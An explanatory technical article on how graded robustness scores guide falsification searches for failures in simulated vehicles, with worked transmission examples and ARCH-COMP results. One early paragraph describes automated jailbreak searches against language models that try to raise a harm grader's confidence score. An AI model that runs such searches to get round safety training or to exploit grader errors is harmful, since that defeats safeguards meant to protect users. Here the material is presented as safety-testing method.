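# Graded closeness-to-failure scores in searches for AI failures, and how they mislead

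## Why searches for failures use graded scores

In a failure search, a program looks for inputs that make a system fail. It tries an input on the system and uses the result to choose another that is more likely to cause a failure. Engineers run such searches on simulated cars, aircraft controllers and pacemakers. AI developers run them on language models, where the input is a piece of text and the failure is a reply the model should not have given. This is called black-box testing because it doesn't require knowledge of how the system works internally. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems, because a formal proof of safety has to cover every possible execution and scales badly.

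Most of these searches rely on a dense score, a number available after every run, failed or not, that is meant to measure how close the run came to failure. Because the search is guided by this score rather than by failure itself, the quality of its findings depends on how well the score tracks failure.

### The search loop

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, write the search loop as a short algorithm. It starts with a budget of simulations and a record of the lowest score so far, initially infinite. In each round, an optimiser uses all the previous inputs and their scores to propose a new input. A simulator runs the system on that input, and a monitor scores the resulting behaviour. If the score is below zero, the loop stops and returns the input as a counterexample, meaning an input that makes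 the system violate its requirement. If the budget runs out first, the loop returns nothing, which does not prove that no counterexample exists. This kind of search is called falsification when the system is a simulated physical system and the requirement is formal.

The input is often a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise, the movements of other vehicles, and changes in the weather. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, as the Stanford AI Lab points out in its overview of the field, so trying them all is infeasible.

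Suppose the monitor returned only "pass" or "fail", and one random input in a million caused a failure. A random search would need a million runs on average to find a failure, and would still have about a 37% chance of finding none in that many runs. A million runs take eleven and a half days at one second per simulation, and 114 years at one hour. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a practically important class of models that need hours for a single simulation. The identical passes before the first failure also give an optimiser no basis for favouring one region of inputs over another, so it does no better than random search.

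A graded score helps a search by ranking the tests that pass. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with speed traces under a limit of 120. Two of the traces obey the limit, so a pass-or-fail monitor cannot separate them, but one runs closer to 120. An optimiser can use that difference to look for more inputs like the one that produced the closer trace.

The only formal condition Corso and colleagues put on a score is that it be at or above some threshold exactly when the run satisfies the requirement. A score of 1 for every pass and 0 for every failure meets this condition but gives the search no guidance. The condition does not specify how the score should order passing runs, on which the search spends nearly all its time.

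### Three kinds of score

When engineers have written a requirement in a formal language, the usual score is robustness, the signed margin by which a run satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). The language is most often signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses requirements on signals over time, such as "speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". A car with a robustness of 5 on that requirement reached a top speed of 115 during those 20 seconds. Robustness in this sense doesn't measure how well the car would cope with other conditions, such as ice.

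For collision avoidance, the common choice is miss distance, the smallest separation between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and a person, during a run. It needs no formal language, but it is closely related to robustness. If the requirement is that two cars always stay at least two metres apart, the robustness is the miss distance minus two metres. In aviation, a single distance may not be enough, because one standard definition of a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues use as an example, requires a horizontal separation under 500 feet and a vertical separation under 100 feet at the same moment. Researchers also often combine miss distance with the likelihood of the disturbances that produced it.

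Language models have no such physical quantity to measure. The usual substitute is a grader, which is a classifier or another language model that reads a reply and returns its confidence that the reply is harmful, often as a number between 0 and 1. A search for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse) can then try to raise this confidence, so here a higher number means a run nearer to failure. The developer picks the threshold for counting a reply as a failure, such as 0.5. Unlike the margin under a speed limit, which is calculated directly from a recorded trace, a grader's confidence is one trained model's estimate about another's output, and it can be wrong about any particular reply.

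### Computing robustness

The idea of robustness as a distance comes from Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, which built on their earlier work. They treat every possible signal as a point in a space, which a requirement divides into signals that satisfy it and signals that violate it. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. A signal's robustness degree is its distance to the other side, positive if the signal satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. In one of their examples, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals can both satisfy this requirement, one by a wide margin and the other so narrowly that a little noise would make it fail.

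In general nobody can write down the full set of satisfying signals, so Fainekos and Pappas also gave a recursive recipe that works upwards from the smallest parts of the formula. They stated it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. A year later, Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* restated it for STL as a small change to ordinary logic. If "true" is written as +1 and "false" as −1, then "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum and "not" is a change of sign. To get margins instead of truth values, only the rule for the smallest parts changes, so that it keeps the number itself instead of just its sign.

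Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of a requirement φ at time t, the rules are:

| Requirement | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate: f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the value of f at that moment |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ, from a to b seconds ahead | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
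| eventually φ, from a to b seconds ahead | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |

"Always" is thus a long chain of "and" over time, and "eventually" is a long chain of "or". Both are special cases of a more general operator, "until". The conditional "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t). The score for a whole run is the formula's robustness at time zero.

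Fainekos and Pappas proved that a signal with a positive score satisfies the requirement and one with a negative score violates it. A score of exactly zero could mean either. They also proved that if a second signal differs from the first at every moment by less than the absolute value of the first signal's score, then both satisfy the requirement or both violate it.

The size of the number is less reliable than its sign, because the recipe can understate the true distance. Suppose a signal stays at 0 and is required at every moment to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow anything between −2 and 2, so the signal is a distance of 2 from violation. The recipe computes a margin of 1 for each range and takes the larger, which gives 1. It never overstates the distance, so the guarantee still holds, but a run that is far from failure can look close to it.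 For a satisfied requirement built only from "and" and "always", the recipe gives the exact distance.

### A speed limit, worked through

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use an example small enough to check by hand, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Its inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. Its outputs are road speed, engine speed and the selected gear. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. The requirement, AT1, is that road speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

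The predicate is 120 − speed ≥ 0, and "always" takes the smallest value of 120 − speed over the window. The robustness of a run is therefore 120 minus the peak speed in the first 20 seconds, which is 120 for a car that stays parked.

The search picks seven throttle values and three brake values at evenly spaced times over the 50 seconds and joins them with smooth curves, so each input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car peaks at 119.6 within the window and the robustness is about +0.4. A pass-or-fail monitor would give this near miss the same result as the parked car. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so the search has found a counterexample. The whole difference comes from a slight easing of the throttle in the first run, which begins at the third point,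 at 16.7 seconds, as the curve heads towards zero at the fourth point, which is outside the window at 25 seconds.

Counterexamples to AT1 are rare. In the ARCH-COMP contest described below, a uniform random search found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Finding none in 15,000 simulations suggests that fewer than about one in 5,000 inputs drawn this way breaks the limit.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a tool, LLM-Falsifier, in which a language model replaces the optimiser. In the simplest version, a small model, gpt-5-nano, received only unnamed dimensions with their ranges, past inputs and their robustness values. It found a violation of AT1 in nine runs out of ten, after 25.2 simulations on average. Some of its advantage over random search probably came not from the score but from the language model's tendency to try round, extreme values such as 0 and 100, which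 leads to full throttle far sooner than uniform draws do. When the prompt also named the throttle and brake and stated the requirement, the average fell to 1.4 simulations. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, given the fullest version of the prompt, succeeded on the first simulation every time, before it had received any score.

### Three questions to ask of a score

A run that crosses the threshold may not be a real failure. For robustness, a negative value implies that the run violates the formula, but errors are still possible in practice. A computer samples a signal only at certain moments and can miss what happens between them, it rounds numbers, and the formula may not express what the engineer meant. If the search reports a run as a failure but an independent check shows that it isn't one, the run is called a spurious failure. Graders have no comparable theorem, and a search that maximises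 a grader's score will also find the grader's errors.

A better score may not mean that a run is nearer to failure, as an example from Donzé and Maler shows. The requirement is that a signal becomes positive at some moment within a time window. One signal stays positive for most of the window, another spikes briefly, and a third rises just before the deadline. All three reach the same height, so they have the same robustness, yet a slight delay would turn the late one into a violation. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. The robustness score also leaves out timing in the near miss on AT1, where the car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are up.

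Even an exact distance can mislead, because robustness measures distance between output signals, while the search can only change inputs. A slight change in throttle might close a margin of 0.4, or no permitted input might close it. Miss distance can mislead too, because cars travelling in opposite directions on an ordinary road routinely pass within a couple of metres of each other, and a search that rewards closeness alone will favour those passes.

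The failures a graded score leads to may not resemble those that would occur in use. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. The transmission model allows full throttle and full brake together, and a counterexample that relied on this would be valid, but few drivers would produce it. It would be an unrepresentative failure, meaning a real failure that is a poor guide to how, or how often, the system would fail in use. Judging whether a failure is representative requires a model of how likely each input is, which neither robustness nor miss distance includes.

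### The ARCH-COMP competition

Much of the evidence on robustness-guided search comes from one contest, the falsification category of the yearly ARCH-COMP (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) competition. Khandait and colleagues set out the rules for 2026, when eight tools took part. Each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, because most of the methods involve chance, and each run may use up to 1,500 simulations. The report gives the number of runs that found a counterexample and the mean and median number of simulations those runs needed. It does not rank tools by computing time, since the teams use different machines. Since 2021 the organisers have also checked submitted counterexamples with their own validator.

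The report lists a random baseline alongside the tools. The baseline draws inputs uniformly and uses no score. Inputs come in two formats. In the free format (Instance 1), teams choose how to build their input signals within the permitted ranges. In the fixed format (Instance 2), signals are piecewise constant, meaning that they hold one value for a while and then jump to another. For the transmission model, these jumps come at most once every five seconds.

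The transmission model has requirements besides the speed limit, and results from the random baseline show how much the requirements differ in difficulty. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations in the successful runs.

| Requirement | Content | Random, free format | Random, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | speed under 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 |
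| AT2 | engine speed under 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (7.6) | 10 (18.8) |
| AT51 | after a shift into first gear, stay there 2.5 s | 1 (923.0) | 10 (20.5) |
| AT52 | the same for second gear | 10 (4.1) | 10 (74.1) |
| AT53 | the same for third gear | 10 (18.6) | 10 (1.5) |
| AT54 | the same for fourth gear | 3 (932.0) | 10 (47.9) |
| AT6a | if engine speed stays under 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays under 35 for 4 s | 10 (74.4) | 10 (156.6) |
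| AT6b | same condition, speed under 50 for 8 s | 10 (251.3) | 10 (472.2) |
| AT6c | same condition, speed under 65 for 20 s | 10 (185.2) | 10 (326.8) |

Results in one format are a poor guide to results in the other. Random search failed on AT51 nine times out of ten in the free format and never in the fixed one, probably because sudden throttle jumps cause gear changes that smoother curves do not. On AT52, it failed more often in the fixed format.

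Comparison with the random-search baseline also helps show whether a score improved the search. On AT2 in the free format, random search needed 7.6 simulations on average, while ATheNA, which guides its search by a weighted mix of robustness and a hand-written score, needed 179.2. On AT1, random search and ATheNA both found nothing in either format, while ForeSee, another robustness-based tool, succeeded in eight of ten runs after 472.6 simulations on average. A graded score is therefore not enough to ensure success, and it can slow the search on an easy requirement.

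The averages need careful reading because they leave out unsuccessful runs. The 923 simulations for AT51 come from a single successful run, and a tool that rarely succeeds can still look fast. The tools' simulation budgets also differed. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, stopped at 100 simulations, while ConBO-LS, a Bayesian method, had to divide its 1,500 among all of a model's requirements. LLM-Falsifier, which its creators compared with the 2025 results, also stopped at 100. Some teams tuned their tools to each requirement, and ATheNA's team reverse-engineered the models to write its extra scores. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

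## When engine speed hides road speed in the score

Many requirements on vehicles involve two signals at once. Zhang and colleagues use the rule that whenever engine speed exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), road speed must exceed 20. Put as an "or", the rule says that at every moment engine speed is at most 4,000 or road speed is above 20. By the usual recipe for robustness, the score of a run is therefore the smallest value, over its 30 seconds, of

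max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

When the engine turns at 2,500 rpm and the car travels at 60, the two terms are 1,500 and 40, so the score for that moment is 1,500. If the car slows to 30, the score is still 1,500. With the car at 60, road speed doesn't affect the score until the engine passes 3,960 rpm, where the engine term drops to 40. Engine margins run into the thousands and road-speed margins into the tens, so the engine margin masks the road-speed margin when the formula compares them. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem.

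A car breaks the rule when its engine speed is high and its road speed is low, as when a driver pulls away hard in a low gear. Suppose one car is doing 15 at 3,500 rpm and another 90 at 3,600 rpm. The first would break the rule if its engine speed rose enough, while the second would also have to slow down by 70. Their scores are 500 and 400, so a search for low scores ranks the second car as closer to breaking the rule.

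In this rule, engine speed hides road speed only until the engine passes 4,000 rpm. The engine's term then becomes negative, and the score follows road speed alone. An "or" fails only when both of its parts fail, so if no input can push the engine past its limit, there is no counterexample to miss. The masking still wastes simulations before road speed starts to count, and by then the search may have converged on fast driving, far from the hard starts that break the rule.

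### A change of unit changes the search

If an engineer records engine speed in revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000 and the engine term at 2,500 rpm becomes 90,000. A road speed of 60 then affects the score only when the engine is within 40 revolutions per hour of its limit, above 3,999.3 rpm. In revolutions per second, the limit is 66.7 and the engine term at 2,500 rpm is 25. This is less than the road-speed term of 40, so the score depends only on road speed.

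Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the same runs still break the rule. It changes only how the score orders the passing runs, but a search depends on that order. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) describes the same limitation in a more expressive logic and traces it to the standard robustness of STL, where an "or" that compares margins in different physical units gives a result with no direct physical meaning.

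When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", the score is the smaller of the two margins, so the signal with small numbers masks the one with large numbers. Here the masking can last for the whole search. Breaking either condition is enough to break the requirement, but the score can keep following a margin that no input can close, even when the other condition would be easy to break.

### The rescaling experiment

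Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by deliberately changing units. They took 15 requirements, five versions each of three formulas, and multiplied one output of the simulated system by a power of ten, adjusting the limit in the requirement to match. Four scale factors per requirement gave 60 test problems, each logically equivalent to its original. They ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and a limit of about ten minutes per run. For comparison, they used Breach, an established falsification program, with CMA-ES, an optimiser that keeps a population of candidate inputs and moves it towards lower scores.

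The clearest result came from a requirement called AT5 (unrelated to AT51 to AT54 in the ARCH-COMP contest). It says that for 30 seconds, road speed must stay below a limit and engine speed must stay below 4,780 rpm. The five versions set the road-speed limit at 133 to 137. The table gives the average number of successful runs out of 30. The second column shows how fast the car must go before road speed affects the ordinary score. This is a rough calculation for the version with a limit of 135, assuming that the engine has come within 30 rpm of its own limit.

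| Road speed multiplied by | Road speed counts from | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | any speed | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 105 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 132 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 134.97 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

The run counts in the paper's appendix give the same averages. At the original scale, for example, Breach succeeded 18, 15, 10, 7 and 6 times on the five versions. At a factor of 10, only two of 150 runs found a violation, both on the easiest version.

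The engine limit explains this. When Zhang and colleagues monitored Breach at a factor of 10, it was searching for inputs that would push the engine past 4,780 rpm, which no permitted input can do. The contest's AT2 shows that this engine passes 4,750 rpm easily, so the engine's margin soon shrinks to less than 30 but stays above zero. The larger the numbers for road speed, the closer the car must be to breaking the speed limit before road speed affects the score.

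Giving both signals similar numbers, the obvious remedy, made things worse. Multiplying speed by 10 turns the requirement into "speed below 1,350 and engine speed below 4,780", and Breach almost stopped finding violations. With a factor of 0.01, which makes the scales far more unequal, it succeeded nearly every time. Success depended on whether the score followed the signal that could actually fail, and a tester usually doesn't know beforehand which signal that is.

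Rescaling had a less regular effect on the other two formulas. One requires road speed to stay above a limit in third gear, and Breach averaged 30.0, 20.2, 15.4 and 19.8 successes at the same four factors. The other limits how far an engine's air-fuel ratio strays from its target, and Breach averaged 14.4, 16.6, 5.2 and 4.8 successes when that deviation was multiplied by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The bandit method stayed between 28.2 and 29.4 on the gear requirement and between 15.0 and 17.8 on the fuel requirement. On the fuel requirement at its original scale, it beat Breach only slightly, 16.4 to 14.4, so most of its benefit there was protection against an unlucky choice of unit.

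### Failures that stay hidden

Rescaling cannot turn a pass into a failure, so the counterexamples Breach found in this experiment were real violations, but it can make Breach miss others. On AT5, Breach found a violation in 148 of 150 runs at a factor of 0.01 and found none in 148 of 150 runs at a factor of 10. A tester whose units corresponded to the factor of 10 could easily have concluded that the car keeps to its speed limit.

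A redundant clause can cause this. The engine never reaches 4,780 rpm, so deleting the engine limit from AT5 would leave exactly the same set of violations, yet the limit's margin controls the score. An engineer might well add such a clause as a sanity check, without expecting it to make the rest of the requirement harder to test.

When both parts of an "and" can fail, masking also affects which failures a search reports, because the search tends to find a failure of the part with the smaller numbers first and then stop. If a tester runs the search many times and counts each kind of failure, the counts partly reflect the choice of units, so they are a poor guide to which failure is more common on the road.

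When a requirement joins two conditions with "or", the search is most likely to miss failures in which one signal has to stay moderate while the other is extreme. This matters in practice because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, most industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, then that must follow", which is equivalent to "either this doesn't happen, or that follows".

### Normalising the signals

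*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* suggests dividing each signal and its threshold by known operating bounds, so that the margins no longer depend on units. This takes almost no computation, but someone has to supply the bounds, and the division has to happen before the formula compares the margins. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses a robustness value rescaled between 0 and 1, which is convenient for training a test generator. But if the rescaling comes after the comparison, it cannot recover a signal that the comparison has already dropped.

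Normalising each margin first does not guarantee a good score either, as AT5 showed. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, make the same point, and a score they wrote by hand illustrates it. The requirement is the contest's AT6a: if engine speed stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, road speed stays under 35 for the first 4 seconds. Their score has two cases:

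- If the engine's peak is below 3,000 rpm, the score is ½ × (35 − peak road speed) / 35.
- Otherwise, the score is peak engine speed / 3,000 − ½.

Both cases produce small numbers without units, and the score is negative exactly when the run breaks the requirement. But a run that peaks at 3,050 rpm scores about 0.52 whether the car reached 40 in the first four seconds or barely moved. The run that reached 40 may need only a slightly gentler throttle to become a counterexample. The score therefore leads the search to slow the engine first, and the car's speed has no effect on the search until then.

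### Letting a bandit choose what to attack

Zhang and colleagues fix this by not comparing the margins at all. They treat the requirement's two parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler doesn't know which slot machine pays better and has to divide a limited number of plays between finding out and playing the one that seems best. Each part of the requirement is a machine, and each play is an attempt to break that part.

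For a requirement that joins two parts with "and", such as AT5, the method keeps two searches, one against the road-speed limit and one against the engine-speed limit. In each round, a bandit algorithm picks one of the two parts. The optimiser proposes an input using only the past results for that part, the simulator runs it, and the monitor computes only that part's margin. An input that gives a negative margin on either part is a counterexample to the whole requirement.

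The bandit needs a reward that is comparable across units. Zhang and colleagues use the fraction by which the search has reduced a part's margin so far:

gain = (largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far

If the road-speed margin has fallen from 40 to 10, the gain is 0.75, and it would be 0.75 in any other unit. The better of the two bandit algorithms they tried, UCB1, picks the part with the highest value of

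average gain + c × √(2 ln(k − 1) / N)

where k is the number of the current round, N is how often the algorithm has already picked that part, and c is a constant. The second term is large for a part that the algorithm has rarely picked, so neither part drops out for good. AT5 needs this term, because the engine can come very close to 4,780 rpm without passing it and so earns a high gain for an attack that can never succeed.

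A rule with an "or" needs one more step, because both parts must fail at the same moment. When the bandit picks road speed in the 4,000 rpm rule, the monitor takes the smallest value of speed − 20, using only moments when the engine is already above 4,000 rpm. When it picks engine speed, the monitor takes the smallest value of 4000 − rpm, using only moments when the car is too slow. On this second measure, the car doing 15 at 3,500 rpm scores 500, and the car doing 90 is left out. A run with no such moments gives the chosen search no guidance, so the method relies on each part being fairly easy to break by itself.

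The method's main drawback is that it runs simulations on the part of the requirement that turns out not to matter. When the ordinary score already follows the right signal, those simulations are wasted. On the third-gear requirement with road speed multiplied by 0.01, Breach succeeded every time in 56.9 seconds on average, while the bandit method took 80.3 seconds and failed a few times. But on 60 other problems that nobody had rescaled, the bandit method did better than Breach overall in both successes and time. Across the eight versions of AT5 in that set, it averaged 28.2 successes out of 30, compared with 14.1 for Breach. The 2019 version of the method handles only requirements with two parts joined by a single "and" or "or".

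### Mixing true-or-false with margins

ForeSee, a tool in the 2026 contest, extends the idea to requirements with many nested parts. Khandait and colleagues describe its score, QB-robustness (for "quantitative" and "Boolean"), as a combination of ordinary margins and true-or-false values. At every "and" or "or" in the formula, ForeSee picks one part, computes its margin, and checks only whether the other parts are true.

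Suppose ForeSee picks road speed in the 4,000 rpm rule. When the engine is at or below 4,000 rpm, the rule is satisfied at any road speed, so the score for that moment is plus infinity. At any other moment, the score is speed − 20. For parts joined by "and", the score is minus infinity if any of the other parts is false, and otherwise it is the margin of the chosen part. Whichever part ForeSee picks, the sign of the score matches the verdict, and the formula never compares rpm with road speed.

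The choice of part still affects how well the search goes. ForeSee chooses with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer Go. The tree's branches are the possible choices at each "and" and "or", and each path ends at a single condition on a signal. ForeSee follows a path to its end, runs the CMA-ES optimiser for ten generations on the resulting score, and credits the path according to how far the score fell. In later rounds it favours the paths that lowered the score more but still explores others, much as the bandit does.

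Each extra condition in the requirement adds another path for ForeSee to try, and if every part is hard to break, there may be no good path. The infinite values also bring back pass-or-fail scoring. If ForeSee is following road speed and the engine never passes 4,000 rpm, every such run gets the same infinite score, even if the engine reached 3,999 rpm in one run and idled in another.

### Valued Booleans

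Another approach still gives the whole formula one score but combines the margins differently. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, tested a logic in which each value is true or false and carries a non-negative number for how strongly true or false it is. For each "and" or "or" in the formula, the tester can choose either the usual rule (minimum for "and", maximum for "or") or an "additive" one.

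Under the additive rule, two true parts with margins x and y combine as x + y for "or" and as 1 / (1/x + 1/y) for "and". At 2,500 rpm and a speed of 60, the 4,000 rpm rule now has a margin of 1,500 + 40 = 1,540. Slowing to 50 lowers it to 1,530, so the search gets some information about road speed from the start. The units still matter, because a drop of 10 in road speed lowers the margin only as much as a rise of 10 rpm in engine speed.

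The same is true of "and". Suppose that in AT5, with road speed multiplied by 1,000, the engine margin is 80 and the road-speed margin is 10,000. The additive score is 79.4. If the car closes half the remaining gap to the speed limit, the score falls only to 78.7. An optimiser could use that difference, but a small change in engine speed would outweigh it.

Eddeland and colleagues point out that under the additive rule, writing the same condition twice halves the margin when the condition is true, whereas under ordinary robustness it has no effect. The wording of a requirement therefore changes the search even when its meaning stays the same. For "if … then" requirements, the tester also has to choose a constant that multiplies the margin of the "if" part, which again means deciding how much one signal should weigh against another.

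"Always" joins the requirements at each moment with "and", so the additive rule changes it too. A run with two near misses sensibly scores lower than a run with one. But Eddeland and colleagues also show a run that comes very close to failing at one moment and has large margins the rest of the time. Under the additive rule, this run scores as safer than one that never comes so close.

Eddeland and colleagues compared the two rules, and a constant score that registered only pass or fail, on four simulated systems with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. No score was best throughout. Two requirements on the transmission model resemble the problem here, because each involves engine speed and another signal with a different scale. The additive rule did clearly better on the one that limits engine speed in fourth gear when the throttle is between 45 and 50. The ordinary rule did clearly better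 on the other, which requires either that road speed stay at or below 85 or that engine speed reach 4,500 rpm at some point. The constant score was usually worse than both rules, but for several requirements it did as well as one of them. It beat both on an artificial system that was included because its margins lead a search away from the failures.

### Keeping a separate score for each requirement

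Engineers usually want to test many requirements on the same system. Joining them all with "and" and minimising the combined score risks masking and wastes information. As Peltomäki and Porres note, a simulation is often slow while computing robustness is fast, so a tool can record the margin of every requirement after each run in little extra time.

They describe minBO, an algorithm by Mathesen and colleagues that does this with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next test. It starts with a batch of random tests and fits one model to each requirement's margins. For each model, it finds the input with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. It tests the most promising of these inputs, adds the new margins to the data and repeats. In its creators' tests, minBO always did at least as well as a similar method that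 used only the smallest margin. It did significantly better where the scale problem was present, including on an F-16 autopilot, but not on the transmission model.

Fitting a model for every requirement at every step takes a lot of computation when there are many requirements. Peltomäki and Porres reduce this computation with a bandit algorithm that, after a warm-up period, trains the model for only one requirement at a time. Their experiments suggest that this can also reduce the number of simulations. Unless someone normalises the margins, minBO's last step still compares improvements in different units. Separate scores also don't prevent masking within a single requirement, where the score is still calculated in the usual way.

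### How the repairs did on AT6b

The contest's AT6b has its scale problem inside a single requirement. It says that if engine speed stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, road speed stays under 50 for the first 8 seconds. Its ordinary robustness is

max(peak engine speed − 3000, 50 − peak road speed in the first 8 seconds)

A counterexample has to reach a speed of 50 in time without the engine ever exceeding 3,000 rpm. A run that peaks at 3,100 rpm and reaches 52 in time is close to being one, but it scores 100, just like a run with the same peak that reaches only 20. ForeSee can separate the two by following the engine margin, because it then gives a finite score only to runs that reached 50 in time.

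The table shows how often each method succeeded in ten runs and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in the successful runs.

| Method | What guides it | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | nothing | 10 (251.3) | 10 (472.2) |
| ForeSee | QB-robustness | 10 (252.4) | 10 (252.4) |
| Part-X | ordinary robustness | 10 (212.2) | 10 (307.9) |
| ConBO-LS | a separate margin for each requirement | 9 (544.6) | 6 (782.2) |
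| ATheNA | robustness mixed with a hand-written score | 8 (280.0) | 9 (293.6) |
| ARIsTEO | robustness on an approximate model | 0 | 4 (981.8) |
| CRLFal | how much each step contributes to a violation | not run | 10 (53.3) |

Khandait and colleagues warn that the tools work so differently that they are hard to compare directly, and they offer their tables only as a starting point. On AT6b, for example, ConBO-LS, a descendant of the minBO approach, shared one budget among all ten transmission requirements, so its 544.6 simulations did not go to AT6b alone, and its results date from 2025. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the car and then checks what it finds on the full model, so its failures may come from a poor approximation rather than from masking.

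In the free format, ForeSee and random search needed almost the same number of simulations. The fixed format is probably the fairer comparison, though, because ForeSee's figures are identical in the two formats and its team used inputs that hold a value and then jump. In the fixed format, ForeSee needed about half as many simulations as random search on AT6b. It also needed fewer on the two related requirements, with 108.2 against 156.6 on AT6a and 149.4 against 326.8 on AT6c. Ten runs are few, however. The number of simulations a random search needs has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so random search's average of 472.2 on AT6b has a standard error of roughly 150. ForeSee was ahead on all three requirements, which suggests a real but moderate advantage. That advantage disappeared when the contest joined the three requirements with "and", where ForeSee needed 163.2 simulations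 and random search 149.0.

Part-X is the best check on whether ordinary robustness hinders the search here. It works on one requirement at a time and models ordinary robustness region by region. It succeeded in every run and needed somewhat fewer simulations than random search in both formats, so masking did not stop a method that also explores widely. CRLFal made the largest gain, needing about a ninth as many simulations as random search. It trains a reinforcement-learning agent with a reward at each step, based on how much the car's behaviour at that moment contributes to a violation.

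A result from Peltomäki and Porres suggests that the choice of inputs can matter more than the score on these requirements. They joined the three AT6 requirements with "and" and searched for violations using their hand-normalised score and a neural network that learns to propose tests. The search found a violation in all 50 attempts, after an average of 22.8 simulations, including 20 random warm-up simulations. minBO had needed 68.7. Peltomäki and Porres noticed that nearly constant throttle and brake settings break these requirements easily, and that a newly trained network tends to propose values near the middle of each range, so the first test it proposed was often already a counterexample. They do not attribute the difference to the score.

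## Gear-change requirements that leave the score flat

Choosing or combining margins well helps only if the margins vary. They hardly vary in the contest's requirements AT51 to AT54, because these requirements concern the selected gear, which is always exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4. Under AT51, whenever the car shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. AT52, AT53 and AT54 set the same rule for second, third and fourth gear. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) suggest in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* that such a rule is meant to prevent the wear that frequent shifting causes.

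### Scoring a gear trace

Computing robustness requires a number for "the car is in first gear", and Akazaki and Hasuo use 1 for true and −1 for false. The rules for "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually" only pick out one of these numbers or change its sign, so a whole run also scores either 1 or −1.

Suppose a car starts in first gear, shifts up at 3 seconds and shifts back into first at 10 seconds. Its score on AT51 depends on how long it then stays there:

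| Stay in first gear after the shift back | Robustness |
|---|---|
| the car never shifts back | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 1 |
| 2.6 seconds | 1 |
| 2.4 seconds | −1 |

The run in which the car stays in first gear for 2.6 seconds is a tenth of a second from failure, but it scores the same as a run in which the car never returns to first gear. Most changes to the throttle don't change the score, so it gives an optimiser no guidance.

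Other ways of turning gears into numbers help only a little. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report plateaus at levels such as 0.5. A tool produces that value if it treats "in first gear" as "gear number between 0.5 and 1.5". Every passing run then scores 0.5 on AT51. On AT54, the score is 2.5 if the car never leaves first gear, 1.5 if it gets no higher than second, and 0.5 once it reaches third. These scores would guide a search towards third gear but no further.

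If the score is flat, a search that uses it should do about as well as one that uses only a pass-or-fail score. Eddeland and colleagues tested this on the requirement that the car stay in the new gear for one second after any shift. The search found a violation in 12 of 20 attempts with ordinary robustness and in 13 with a constant pass-or-fail score. It found one in only 4 attempts with their additive scoring rule, which varies on this requirement because it accumulates over time, so a score that varies is not necessarily a better guide.

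Plateaus can come from the way a requirement is written as well as from discrete outputs. Eddeland and colleagues describe engineers who draw their requirements as block diagrams whose final output is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tool that scores this output gets only two values, even if the diagram contains ordinary limits on road speed and engine speed. To recover the margins, the tool has to translate the diagram back into those limits.

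### What a language model could and could not infer

LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model as its optimiser, ranked first or joint first against the 2025 tools on 14 of 21 contest requirements when run with gpt-5-mini and the fullest prompt. On six of them, it found a violation on the first simulation in every run.

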